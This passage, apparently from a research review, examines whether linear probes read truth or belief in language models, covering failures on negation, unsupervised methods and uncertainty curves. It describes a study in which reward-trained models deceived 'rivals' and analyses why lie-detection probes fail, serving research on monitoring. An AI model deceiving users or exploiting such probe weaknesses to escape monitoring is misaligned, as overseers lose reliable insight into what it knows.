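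The model may still use the general direction despite these small effects. The questions tested only factual knowledge, while the general direction also reflected sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Earlier sections also showed that the best direction for reading a feature can be poor for steering. Marks and Tegmark found a direction that transferred between factual subjects and strongly affected verdicts, so the doubt about whether models use these directions applies mainly to those broad enough to cover lying as well.

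*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a more extreme case in which, after training with rewards, a model never answered a "rival" truthfully. A linear readout recovered the truth perfectly, but adding the readout's direction in small amounts produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any strength.

If the truth direction that works across the most domains is the one the model uses least, a probe that finds it may be combining signals that the model uses separately. The probe could still monitor the domains it was trained on. But suppose it reads a + b, the sum of the truth directions for two domains, and truth in a new domain lies along a third direction, c, perpendicular to both. The probe would then give true and false statements in the new domain the same scores, however accurate it was in the first two. A direction that the model itself used in many domains would be more likely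 to work in a new one, and would be a better candidate for a belief.

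## When a truth probe reads surface features or the expected answer

A probe that combines several directions can fail even on statements very close to its training data. Sometimes adding the word "not" is enough.

### Negated statements

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. These probes worked well even on subjects missing from their training data, but almost all the statements were affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for LLaMA-30B and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than chance. The probes still did poorly on negated scientific facts after 550 negated statements about companies and the affirmative versions of the test statements were added to the training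 data.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained this kind of failure in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). In their account, true and false statements differ along two directions. A general direction g works for any statement, and a polarity-sensitive direction p reverses when the statement is negated. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

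h = t g + t s p

where the lengths of g and p show how strongly the model encodes each.

Affirmative statements have s = 1, so the true ones lie at g + p and the false ones at −(g + p). A difference of means trained on them points along g + p. Negated statements lie at t(g − p), so their score on this probe is

(g + p)·t(g − p) = t(|g|² − |p|²)

True negated statements still score above false ones if g is longer than p, the same as them if g and p are equally long, and below them if p is longer.

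In a dataset about cities, the product ts is 1 for both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China", and −1 for both sentences with Japan in place of China. So p could encode whether the city and the country belong together, which is the association that Marks and Tegmark suspected. Truth is the product of this association and polarity. A linear probe can't compute that product from two separate directions, just as it couldn't compute a disc's colour in the Othello model. The model has to compute the product first, which may take several layers.

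### Early layers and harder statements

Poulis and colleagues measured how the balance between the two directions changes across layers in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, p accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and g for about 0.1. If we use these shares for |p|² and |g|², the formula gives true affirmative statements a score of 0.48 and true negated statements a score of −0.28, so the probe should rank negated statements backwards.

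Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 through layer 10. At layer 12, which Bürger and others had analysed, the two directions had equal shares of about 0.33. In the middle layers g became dominant, and the probes then worked on negated statements too. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional account describes a stage in the model's processing, not a general property of truth directions.

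A researcher who tested only on affirmative statements would have had no reason to prefer layer 20 to layer 5.

Later layers don't solve the problem for statements that take several steps to check. One dataset contained claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", and another made similar claims about lists of five cities. With two cities, the model can check each one without counting. At layer 25, a probe trained on the five-city claims had an AUROC of 0.82 on new five-city claims, but a probe trained on the two-city claims had an AUROC of only 0.57 on them. The truth of the five-city claims was therefore partly decodable, but along a different direction from the one learned from the two-city claims.

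Arithmetic gave a similar result. A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities, but did much worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three. In this case the number of steps mattered more than the subject. Equations with more operations were also longer, though, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that length contributed.

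The truth direction a probe finds can also depend on the text around a statement. When the question "Is the following correct?" came before a simple factual statement, the direction was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. The probes also transferred badly between the two formats at some layers. This is stronger evidence of a difference than the angle, because perpendicular probes can still measure nearly the same thing, as the last section explained.

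### Unfamiliar wording

A probe might also depend on a statement being worded in a familiar way. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this by making statements look less and less like ordinary training text. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

If a model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. If a typo lowers the probability of one of them to 1/1,000, the perplexity rises to about 7.

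The researchers added typos and stray punctuation to the statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on the altered statements. A probe trained on clean text could fail on these statements only because its direction no longer fits, and training a new probe can find the direction that now works best.

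The new probes still did worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes, small neural networks and the model's own true-or-false answers all started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements, but their scores fell as the statements' perplexity rose. The decline was about as steep on exam questions that the model normally answered correctly. Other models showed similar declines, although the rate varied a lot. Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge depends on a superficial resemblance to their training data.

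Two of their results don't fit a simple account based on familiarity. Translation lowered the AUROC considerably without raising perplexity, and subjects with more familiar wording were not consistently more robust. Negation, however, did not harm the retrained neural-network probes. This suggests that the activations did contain the information, and that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed because of how they were trained.

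The decline may also exaggerate how much knowledge is lost, because the activation probes read only the last token. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found that a typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but most of the effect faded within about ten tokens. The paper studied probes for malicious prompts, but a typo near the end of a statement could disturb a truth probe in the same way, even if the model still understood the sentence.

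Typos and odd word order are also unusual tests. Users of a truth probe would most like to know whether it gives the same answer when someone rephrases a claim naturally, and the evidence on that is poor.

The most dramatic drop in probe performance comes from *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026), where AUROCs fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions. These probes were trained to tell apart the activations of two copies of each model, one trained on correct answers and the other on incorrect ones, so they didn't separate true statements from false ones within a single model. Two copies trained on random data unrelated to honesty were almost as easy to tell apart, with AUROCs of about 0.99 to 1.00, so training changes activations detectably whatever its content.

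That fingerprint may explain the fall. For four of the five models, the probes still worked almost perfectly on a different set of exam questions, and it would be strange if a direction that worked on new subjects failed because of new wording. Zolfaghari acknowledges that the copies used in the paraphrase test may have been trained with different settings. If so, a probe that had learned to recognise the original copies would fail however the questions were worded.

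*The Confidence Manifold* tested its probes on "paraphrases" that keep the original answer's wording. One of the five is the original answer, and the other four put a stock phrase such as "To be precise," or "Simply put," in front of it. The last token, where the probes read, doesn't change. The probes, trained on answers to TruthfulQA questions, had an AUROC of 0.926 on these versions of answers to new questions. This result shows that they can tolerate an introductory phrase, but it doesn't show that they can tolerate a change of wording.

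### Searching for truth without labels

A probe can learn a statement's wording instead of its truth, and Levinstein and Herrmann point out that it could also learn whether the statement is commonly believed or matches what textbooks contain. Researchers can label only statements they know to be true or false, and most of those are true exactly when they match textbooks.

One response is to do without labels. Burns and others proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). The method looks for a direction that obeys the logic of negation:

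1. Write each question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and save an activation from each text.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, do the same for "No", and rescale both sets. This removes most of the difference made by the answer word itself.
3. Train a probe that gives each text a probability p of being true, minimising

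loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The loss is also lower when the probabilities are more extreme. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are consistent but give a loss of 0.16, whereas 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of only 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann note that we therefore can't take the output as the model's degree of confidence.

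A more basic problem is that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking a property other than truth. Let b be 1 if a question has some property, such as an even number of words, and 0 otherwise. A probe that sets p(yes) = b and p(no) = 1 − b has probabilities that add up to one, and the smaller of them is zero. Its loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible, even though it ignores which answer is true. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this for every such property in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*.

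The proof shows that these probes exist, but not that a linear probe can take this form or that training would find it. To check, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to judge as positive or negative. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, after the proposed answer. Without these words, CCS and two other unsupervised methods identified the reviews' sentiment well. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, predicted the added word perfectly instead.

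In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character named Alice and her opinion of each review. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that the probes may have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer, so the results don't establish that the methods found a representation of what Alice believes. CCS needs opposite scores for the two halves of a pair, but a direction that encoded only Alice's opinion would give both halves the same score. The probe must therefore depend on some combination of the opinion and the answer, and the simplest combination is whether they match.

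A third test avoids this by never giving Alice's opinion of the text to be classified. Chinchilla had to identify the topic of a text after reading examples in which Alice, who dislikes capitalism, always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong topic for new texts about companies, as Alice would have, but were accurate on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the right topic.

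The consistency condition may contribute little even when CCS works. CCS's answers agreed closely with those of a method that takes the direction along which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ most. Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes that reached a very low loss on plain statements and their negations but were only 50% to 57% accurate. The minimum is 50% because researchers swap the probe's two labels if it does worse.

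### Allies and rivals

Training on correct labels would have prevented the mistake about Banana and Shed, since logistic regression trained that way worked well in the same experiments. But correct labels can't help when a second set of labels matches them on every training example.

Jayabahu built such a case in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, where a model never told a "rival" the truth. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to values changes on every trial, so predicting a particular letter isn't enough.

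| Label | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 |
| Expected answer | 1 | 0 |

The two labels are confounded on ally trials because they always match. Jayabahu compared probes trained only on ally trials with probes trained on both ally and rival trials. The table gives their AUROCs for the true value on new rival trials, measured at the last layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies | Trained on both |
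|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, told to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

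Because both probes read the same activations, the last column rules out the possibility that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe. The figure of 0.006 alone could suggest that it had.

The low score has a simpler explanation. On ally trials, the true value and the expected answer give identical labels, so training a probe to predict either one produces the same probe. On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to one. A probe that scores 0.006 for the true value therefore scores 0.994 for the expected answer.

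This is the same problem as negation. The earlier formula applies if s is 1 for an ally and −1 for a rival, and p encodes the expected answer. A probe trained on allies reverses the order on rivals when p is longer than g. The labels don't determine which is longer, and in the last two rows of the table the probe mostly kept the right order.

However, polarity reverses probes in early layers, and the expected answer reversed them in later ones. In the models that Jayabahu plotted, the ally-trained probes read the true value perfectly at some layer before the expected answer reversed them. In Llama-3.1-8B, polarity stopped dominating at around layer 12, and in the version trained to deceive, the expected answer had completely reversed the probe by layer 18. That leaves few layers free of both problems, although the comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks.

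Jayabahu sets out most of the following limits on the perfect scores in the last column. Training on both kinds of trial doubled the number of examples, from about 350 to 700, so some of the improvement could come from having more data. This training also requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which a developer may not have. And since the prompt states the secret value, the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model worked out.

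Jayabahu checked that last possibility by making the model infer the value from a comparison of two queue lengths. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both kinds of trial could read a stated value by layer 4, but for inferred values it was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This delay suggests that the model computed the value. But none of the models reliably deceived rivals when they had to infer the value, and three attempts to train one to do so with rewards failed. The clearest reversal therefore comes from the version that states the answer in the prompt.

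### Building a dataset that separates the labels

These failures suggest how to build a better dataset. Suppose an unwanted feature f, with values of 1 and −1, matches truth in a share q of the examples, and half the examples are true. If the model encodes the feature along a vector k, the difference of means is

2g + 2(2q − 1)k

With q = 1, the labels are fully confounded and all of k remains. With q = 1/2, it disappears. At 90% agreement, 80% of k is still there, so a few exceptions do little to correct a difference of means. (Logistic regression can gain more from them, because it has to classify them correctly too.)

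For negation, f is the product ts, which matches truth whenever the statement is affirmative. With the layer 7 figures from Poulis and colleagues, the probe ranks negated statements correctly only if

0.1 − (2q − 1) × 0.38 > 0

This requires q below 0.63, so more than 37% of the statements would have to be negated. An even split is safer and removes p completely. The same reasoning applies to allies and rivals, popular myths and surprising truths, and any other feature that might explain the labels. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) call for training data of this kind after testing lie probes on role-play.

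Researchers should report a probe's accuracy separately for each combination of truth and the feature it might be reading instead, such as negation. If a test set has nine affirmative statements for every negated one, a probe can be 90% accurate while getting every negated statement wrong. These separate results are also better for choosing which layer to probe than accuracy on more examples from the training dataset.

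All versions of a statement should be kept together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a probe can succeed by matching a test example to its near-copy in the training data. Zolfaghari found that an early version of the fingerprint test had separated such versions, which produced suspiciously perfect scores.

Balancing known features doesn't protect against unknown ones, which is a reason to train on several unrelated datasets. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other sets of questions, depending on the model. Training on several datasets and testing on one left out of training raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five models trained to follow instructions, but hardly helped for three older GPT-2 models.

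When comparing prompts or models, it also makes sense to report results from both a probe retrained for each condition and a single fixed probe. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different instructions for dealing with rivals. When a new probe was trained on the ally trials for each instruction, the AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation of truth. A single probe, trained once under another instruction, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one instruction, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. Most of the apparent change had come from retraining the probe. Fixed probes can fail too, since those trained on stated values fell as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the value.

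None of this can separate truth from what the people who wrote the labels believe, because the two match wherever the labels are correct. Farquhar and colleagues raise the same difficulty for models that know things people don't. If a model had learned that a widely accepted claim was false, people who accept the claim would still label it true, and the probe's correct answer would count as an error.

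## What would make an internal state a belief

A probe that tracked truth perfectly wouldn't be reading a model's beliefs, because beliefs can be wrong. If the model has learned the wrong date for a battle, a probe that reads its beliefs should score the wrong date as true.

Researchers use "belief" in two senses. In the first, believing a proposition means taking it to be true, as most people do with "Paris is in France." In the second, a belief is a probability distribution over something unobserved, such as an opponent's card, and it changes as evidence comes in. The senses overlap, since being 80% confident in a proposition amounts to a distribution over two possibilities, but researchers study them differently. For the first, they investigate whether an internal state plays the role that beliefs play in a mind. For the second, they use problems for which they can calculate the ideal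 distribution, then look for that distribution in the activations.

### Four criteria

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for the first sense: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees, and the better a state meets them, the more it helps to think of it as a belief.

With people, one can measure confidence by paying for it. Suppose someone reports a confidence of x in a claim and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² if it is false. If their real confidence is c, they can expect

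1 − c(1 − x)² − (1 − c)x²

The derivative of this with respect to x is 2(c − x), so the payment is highest when x = c, which is the honest answer. A language model can't receive the money and might not want it. But researchers can inspect and change every number inside the model, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs there.

Accuracy means that the state is mostly right about things the model should know. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it performs well, and a state that was usually wrong without harming performance would not help explain that. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, which would be fairer to a model trained on falsehoods but much harder to test. Accuracy alone also does not solve the problem of confounded labels, because researchers can test it only on settled facts.

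Coherence requires the readings to roughly obey the laws of probability and to stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. The method should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.8 to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and 0.2 to "Paris is in Spain". It could be 100% accurate on a test set without negations, but it would be incoherent, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1 and these add up to 1.6.

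The incoherence also reduces accuracy when the test includes negations. Whichever of the two sentences about France is true, the squared errors add up to 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, compared with 0.5 if both answers were 0.5. In general, if the two readings add up to 1 + e, subtracting e/2 from each lowers the total squared error by e²/2 in either case.

A coherent probe can still measure the wrong thing, as the tests of contrast-consistent search showed. Incoherence may also come from a fault in the probe's training, which partly explains the failures on negated statements. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), the probes' readings shifted with neighbouring sentences that should have made no difference. A more demanding test in the same paper checks whether moving a premise along the truth direction also moves a sentence that follows from it.

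Uniformity means that one decoding method works for every subject. A model could store truth along a single axis but have true statements about cities at one end and true statements about numbers at the other. Each subject could have a perfect probe, but Herrmann and Levinstein would count the two probes as different methods, and we wouldn't know which end meant "true" for a new subject.

They call this a pragmatic requirement, because it concerns how useful the representation is to researchers. A model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense. If researchers discovered a rule for where to look, for instance that the truth of compound sentences appears in later layers, they could decode more subjects with one method. Oddly, a state could then become more belief-like without any change in the model.

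Use means that the model relies on the state as a belief when producing its output. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If pushing that activation towards "false" makes the model recommend a newspaper instead, it was probably using the belief. This would be stronger evidence than changing a verdict from "TRUE" to "FALSE", because the belief has to combine with other information to affect the advice.

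But the effect that changing an internal state should have on a model's answers, if the state is a belief, depends on the model's goal. A helpful model and a deceptive one both need accurate beliefs but give opposite advice. In the earlier experiment with allies and rivals, changing the stored value from 0 to 1 should change the answer to an ally from 0 to 1 and the answer to a rival from 1 to 0. Without knowing how the model treats each user, a researcher couldn't tell which change showed that the model was using the value as a belief.

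### Applying the criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four criteria, using linear probes on the residual stream and on individual attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as use. They found moderate coherence, which they measured with calibrated probes, whose probabilities should match how often they are right, and by testing probes on other datasets. Training on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains. Results were most encouraging for individual heads.

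Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, under certain philosophical accounts, language models can have propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is true or wanting it to be true. One such account is minimal functionalism, a form of the view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays.

The directions they used to read truth also steered the models, which counts in their favor because other studies have found good detectors that had no effect when used for steering, or had the opposite effect. Their evidence for belief is still incomplete in two respects. First, showing that a model uses a direction as a belief requires that steering produce the particular change a different belief would produce, and steering can reliably change behavior in other ways, such as by making one answer word more likely. Second, a probe that adds up several separate truth directions would also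 be expected to give consistent directions after varied training.

A direction could also score well on all four criteria without showing what the model itself takes to be true. Suppose a model had a direction for what most people think. It would be accurate on settled facts and mostly coherent. It could work in every subject, and training a model to predict what people write would favor using it. Herrmann and Levinstein raise the same objection to accuracy and coherence taken separately, and hope that use will help rule out some candidates. Use can do this only where popular opinion conflicts with the model's own evidence.

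Philosophers do not agree that models meet even these criteria. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports that Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on use unclear.

### Whether the role is enough

Functionalists have the most direct reason to call such states beliefs. On their view, if a state carries information about the world and guides what the system does, it doesn't matter that the system consists of matrices. A common objection, made by Shanahan and by Bender and others, is that a language model only predicts the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and people still track the truth in many areas because it helps them reproduce. Whether language models similarly track the truth because it helps them predict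 the next word is then largely an empirical question.

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can show whether an internal state is a belief, because the same evidence would fit a state that philosophers call acceptance. A defence lawyer may accept, for the length of a trial, that a client is innocent, and plan everything around that without believing it. Acceptances guide behavior, occur in many domains and have to be fairly coherent, so they could meet much the same criteria as beliefs. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede add that a truth direction the model rarely used would be quite unlike a human belief, even if it predicted truth accurately.

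This objection suggests an experiment in which researchers hold the evidence for a claim fixed, change the consequences of being wrong, and see whether a probe's reading changes. Friedman and Duede think that designing the dataset would be a research project in itself. The result would also be open to dispute, because some philosophers think that human beliefs are fragmented, so that a person can believe different things in different contexts. On that view, an internal state could still be a belief even if the probe's reading of it changed with the context.

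Interpretationists instead attribute the beliefs that make the best sense of what someone says and does, a view Herrmann and Levinstein trace to Donald Davidson and David Lewis. This requires assuming that most of the person's beliefs are true and consistent. Davidson and Lewis called versions of this assumption the principle of charity, and it is one source of the accuracy and coherence criteria. On this view, a model could have a belief even if no probe ever found a direction for it, as with the rule in the earlier chess program example.

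Interpretationism also gives a reason not to say that a model has beliefs. If its answers to the same question change with small changes in wording, there may be no single set of beliefs that makes sense of them. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs from a model's behavior alone, partly because models did little except produce text. Models that act as agents provide more behavior to interpret. Friedman and Duede want researchers to start by studying behavior across many realistic settings, using probes as part of that work.

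### Statements that are neither true nor false

All of this assumes that a statement is either true or false. *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) adds a third label, "neither", for two kinds of statement. Fictional statements, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, are about well-known stories. Synthetic statements use invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

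A third label changes what coherence requires. Let T, F and N be the probabilities that a statement is true, false or neither, so that T + F + N = 1. Negating the statement swaps true and false, so the negation is true with probability F. The statement and its negation therefore have probabilities of being true that add up to

T + F = 1 − N

Readings of 0.1 for "Norminsk is in Jamoates" and 0.1 for its negation are now coherent, with N = 0.8. Readings of 0.8 and 0.8 are still incoherent, because N would have to be −0.6. A probe with only two labels can't represent N, so a reading of 0.5 could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the statement has no truth value.

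Dies and colleagues used a three-way probing method from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025). Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically, so a low score for truth is not the same as a high score for falsehood. They also found that common probing methods failed to give a reliable direction that transferred, and sometimes did worse than asking the model.

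To test how stably models represent truth, Dies and colleagues trained a probe in each of sixteen models to separate true statements from all others. They then relabeled as true some of the statements that had been labeled neither true nor false, retrained the probe, and counted how many truths it no longer classified as true. Relabeling synthetic statements caused the most losses, up to 32.7%. Relabeling fictional statements, which had more distinctive activations, caused fewer. In a second version, they put 100 of the "neither" statements in the prompt and asked the model whether a true statement was true, false or neither. Synthetic statements again caused the most losses, and models stopped recognizing up to 36.3% of the truths they had recognized before.

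Dies and colleagues describe these losses as retractions of beliefs, but that description suits only the second test. The first test changes the labels but not the model, so it shows how far the boundary between classes moves. It is also doubtful that the label "neither" matches how the model represents Norminsk. Nothing in the sentence shows that the city is invented, so a model might represent it as an obscure town about which it has no information. The results do show that a probe trained only on true and false statements may give unfamiliar claims a score that has little to do with truth or falsity.

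### A sentence that no truth probe can classify

Some sentences defeat every truth probe, however many labels it has. In *Truth is not a direction*, a blog post from July 2026, Jansma considers this one:

"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

If a language can describe a probe, it can contain a sentence stating that the probe scores that same sentence as false. If the sentence is true, the probe scores it as false, and if it is false, the probe scores it as true. The probe is wrong either way, so no probe can be right about every sentence in a language that can describe it. Alfred Tarski used this kind of argument, called a diagonal argument, to show that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for all its own sentences.

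Allowing scores between 0 and 1 solves the simplest case. "This sentence is not true" asserts its own negation, so its truth score x must equal 1 − x, which gives x = 0.5. But no score works for "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5". If its score is 0.5 or above, the sentence is false and should score 0, and if its score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should score 1.

Jansma also tried the attack on a small Qwen3.5-4B probe trained on 120 sentences. The probe was 94% accurate on 36 held-out sentences and correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", but its scores for the paradoxical sentences were scattered.

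The argument applies to linear directions, nonlinear probes, and any other method that the language can describe. As Jansma stresses, it doesn't make probes less useful for ordinary claims. Mathematicians have carried on without a general definition of truth, and someone monitoring a model rarely needs to evaluate a sentence about the monitor.

It also doesn't rule out a perfect readout of belief. Suppose the probe reports exactly what the model takes to be true. If the probe scores the paradoxical sentence as true, the sentence is false, and the model has a false belief. If the probe scores the sentence as false, the sentence is true, and the model is wrong to reject it. In both cases the probe correctly reports what the model believes, even though the model is mistaken.

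### Belief as a probability distribution

For belief in the second sense, researchers can compare a model's internal state with a correct answer they calculate themselves. The usual setting is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The belief state of an observer who sees only the symbols is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

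Take an invented process with three hidden states. From A it emits F and moves to B, from B it emits F and moves to C, and from C it emits Q and returns to A. The output repeats F, F, Q. An observer who starts with no idea of the state has the belief (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Each new symbol updates it:

| Symbols seen | Belief in A, B, C | Chance that F comes next |
|---|---|---|
| none | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅔ |
| F | 0, ½, ½ | ½ |
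| F, F | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| F, F, Q | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| F, F, Q, F | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |

The general rule is to multiply the belief by a matrix T, then divide the result by its sum so that the entries add up to one. Entry (i, j) of T is the probability of emitting the observed symbol while moving from state i to state j.

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next symbol, but their belief states differ, and so do their predictions for the symbol after that. A network that predicts well over the long run therefore has to keep track of more than its prediction for the next symbol. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state, and the beliefs that can occur form a pattern that depends on the process. In 2024, Shai and others trained small transformers on such sequences and found that the activations encoded the belief states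 linearly.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found the same in six ordinary language models with no training for the task. They gave the models 20,000 letters from each of 40 processes, most newly designed, and trained linear probes to predict the belief state from activations late in the sequence. At the best layer, the R² on held-out positions was between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. When they shuffled the belief states among the activations, the R² was extremely low.

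A probe might succeed by reading only the next-letter probabilities. In one family of processes, these probabilities completely determine the belief state, so no linear probe could distinguish the two. In the other families, the belief state contains more information than the probabilities, and the probes recovered more, in line with the theory. The models also seem to use this information, since patching and steering within the directions the probes found left the predictions about as good as before, but inserting an unrelated belief state made them much worse.

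Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a simple predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues found that the models' activations usually contained enough information for better predictions than the models made, so part of a belief state can be decodable without affecting the output.

These are beliefs about whatever is producing the text, unlike a belief that Paris is in France. Such a belief state would include whether a statement is true only where that helps to predict what comes next, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' account of how truth directions form.

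### Beliefs that lie on a curve

A model's representation of a distribution over a continuous quantity can have a more complicated shape. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, sampled from a normal distribution (bell curve). The model never received the distribution's mean or standard deviation (a measure of spread). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution, so it had inferred both.

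When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's own mean followed quickly. Its spread first widened, then took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Sarfati and colleagues compared this with an ideal observer who assumes that all the numbers come from one distribution. After 300 new numbers, that observer's mean would be

(1,000 × 300 + 300 × 700) / 1,300 ≈ 392

with a standard deviation of about 196. Llama adapted much faster. That doesn't make it a worse reasoner, since an observer who allowed for sudden changes would also abandon the old mean quickly. After several such jumps in one prompt, the model adapted faster still.

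Sarfati and colleagues averaged the activations for different distributions. The averages followed one smooth curve as the mean went from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed, and another as the spread changed with the mean fixed. Adding the two curves didn't reproduce the surface that the activations formed when both mean and spread varied, so the model doesn't store the two quantities independently.

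This causes the same problem with straight-line steering as in the weekday circle. To move the mean from 300 to 500, Sarfati and colleagues added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300 at the last layer. The mean moved, but the predicted spread became much wider, as if the model had become less certain. When they moved the activations along the curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100.

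Normal distributions don't in themselves require a curve. At the last layer, ignoring the final rescaling, a halfway activation averages the two sets of scores. An exact normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 100 needs a score of −(x − μ)²/20,000 for each number x, plus a constant. For the means 300 and 700, the average of the two squares is

½[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] = (x − 500)² + 200²

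The last term is the same for every x, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The result would be a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the original spread. The widening therefore comes from how Llama approximates these distributions, perhaps because its probabilities fall off too slowly far from the mean. Another model might store the same belief along a straighter path.

Linear probes could still read the mean well. Sarfati and colleagues trained one probe direction for each of nine means between 300 and 700. Together, these identified the right mean 87% of the time in the first layer and 99% in the last, compared with 11% for guessing. The directions changed gradually, so the researchers could estimate the one for 350 from those for 300 and 400. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 became less accurate the further along the curve it was tested, so reading the whole range took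 several linear probes, each suited to a different part. Steering with a smoothly changing combination of these directions also preserved the spread, though only for means between about 300 and 500.

Sarfati and colleagues worked only with numbers, and nobody has shown that confidence in an ordinary claim follows a curve. If it does, a truth probe could mismeasure uncertainty. Suppose a model represented a confidence of c as the point (−cos πc, sin πc) on a half circle. Claims it was certain were false would be at (−1, 0), claims it was certain were true at (1, 0), and claims it gave even odds at (0, 1). A probe trained on the claims the model was certain about would measure only the first coordinate. For a claim the model held with 75% confidence, the probe would give 0.71 on a scale from −1 to 1, which converts to a probability of 85%. To correct the error, researchers would need examples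 for which they already knew the model's confidence, and datasets of plainly true and plainly false statements don't contain such examples.

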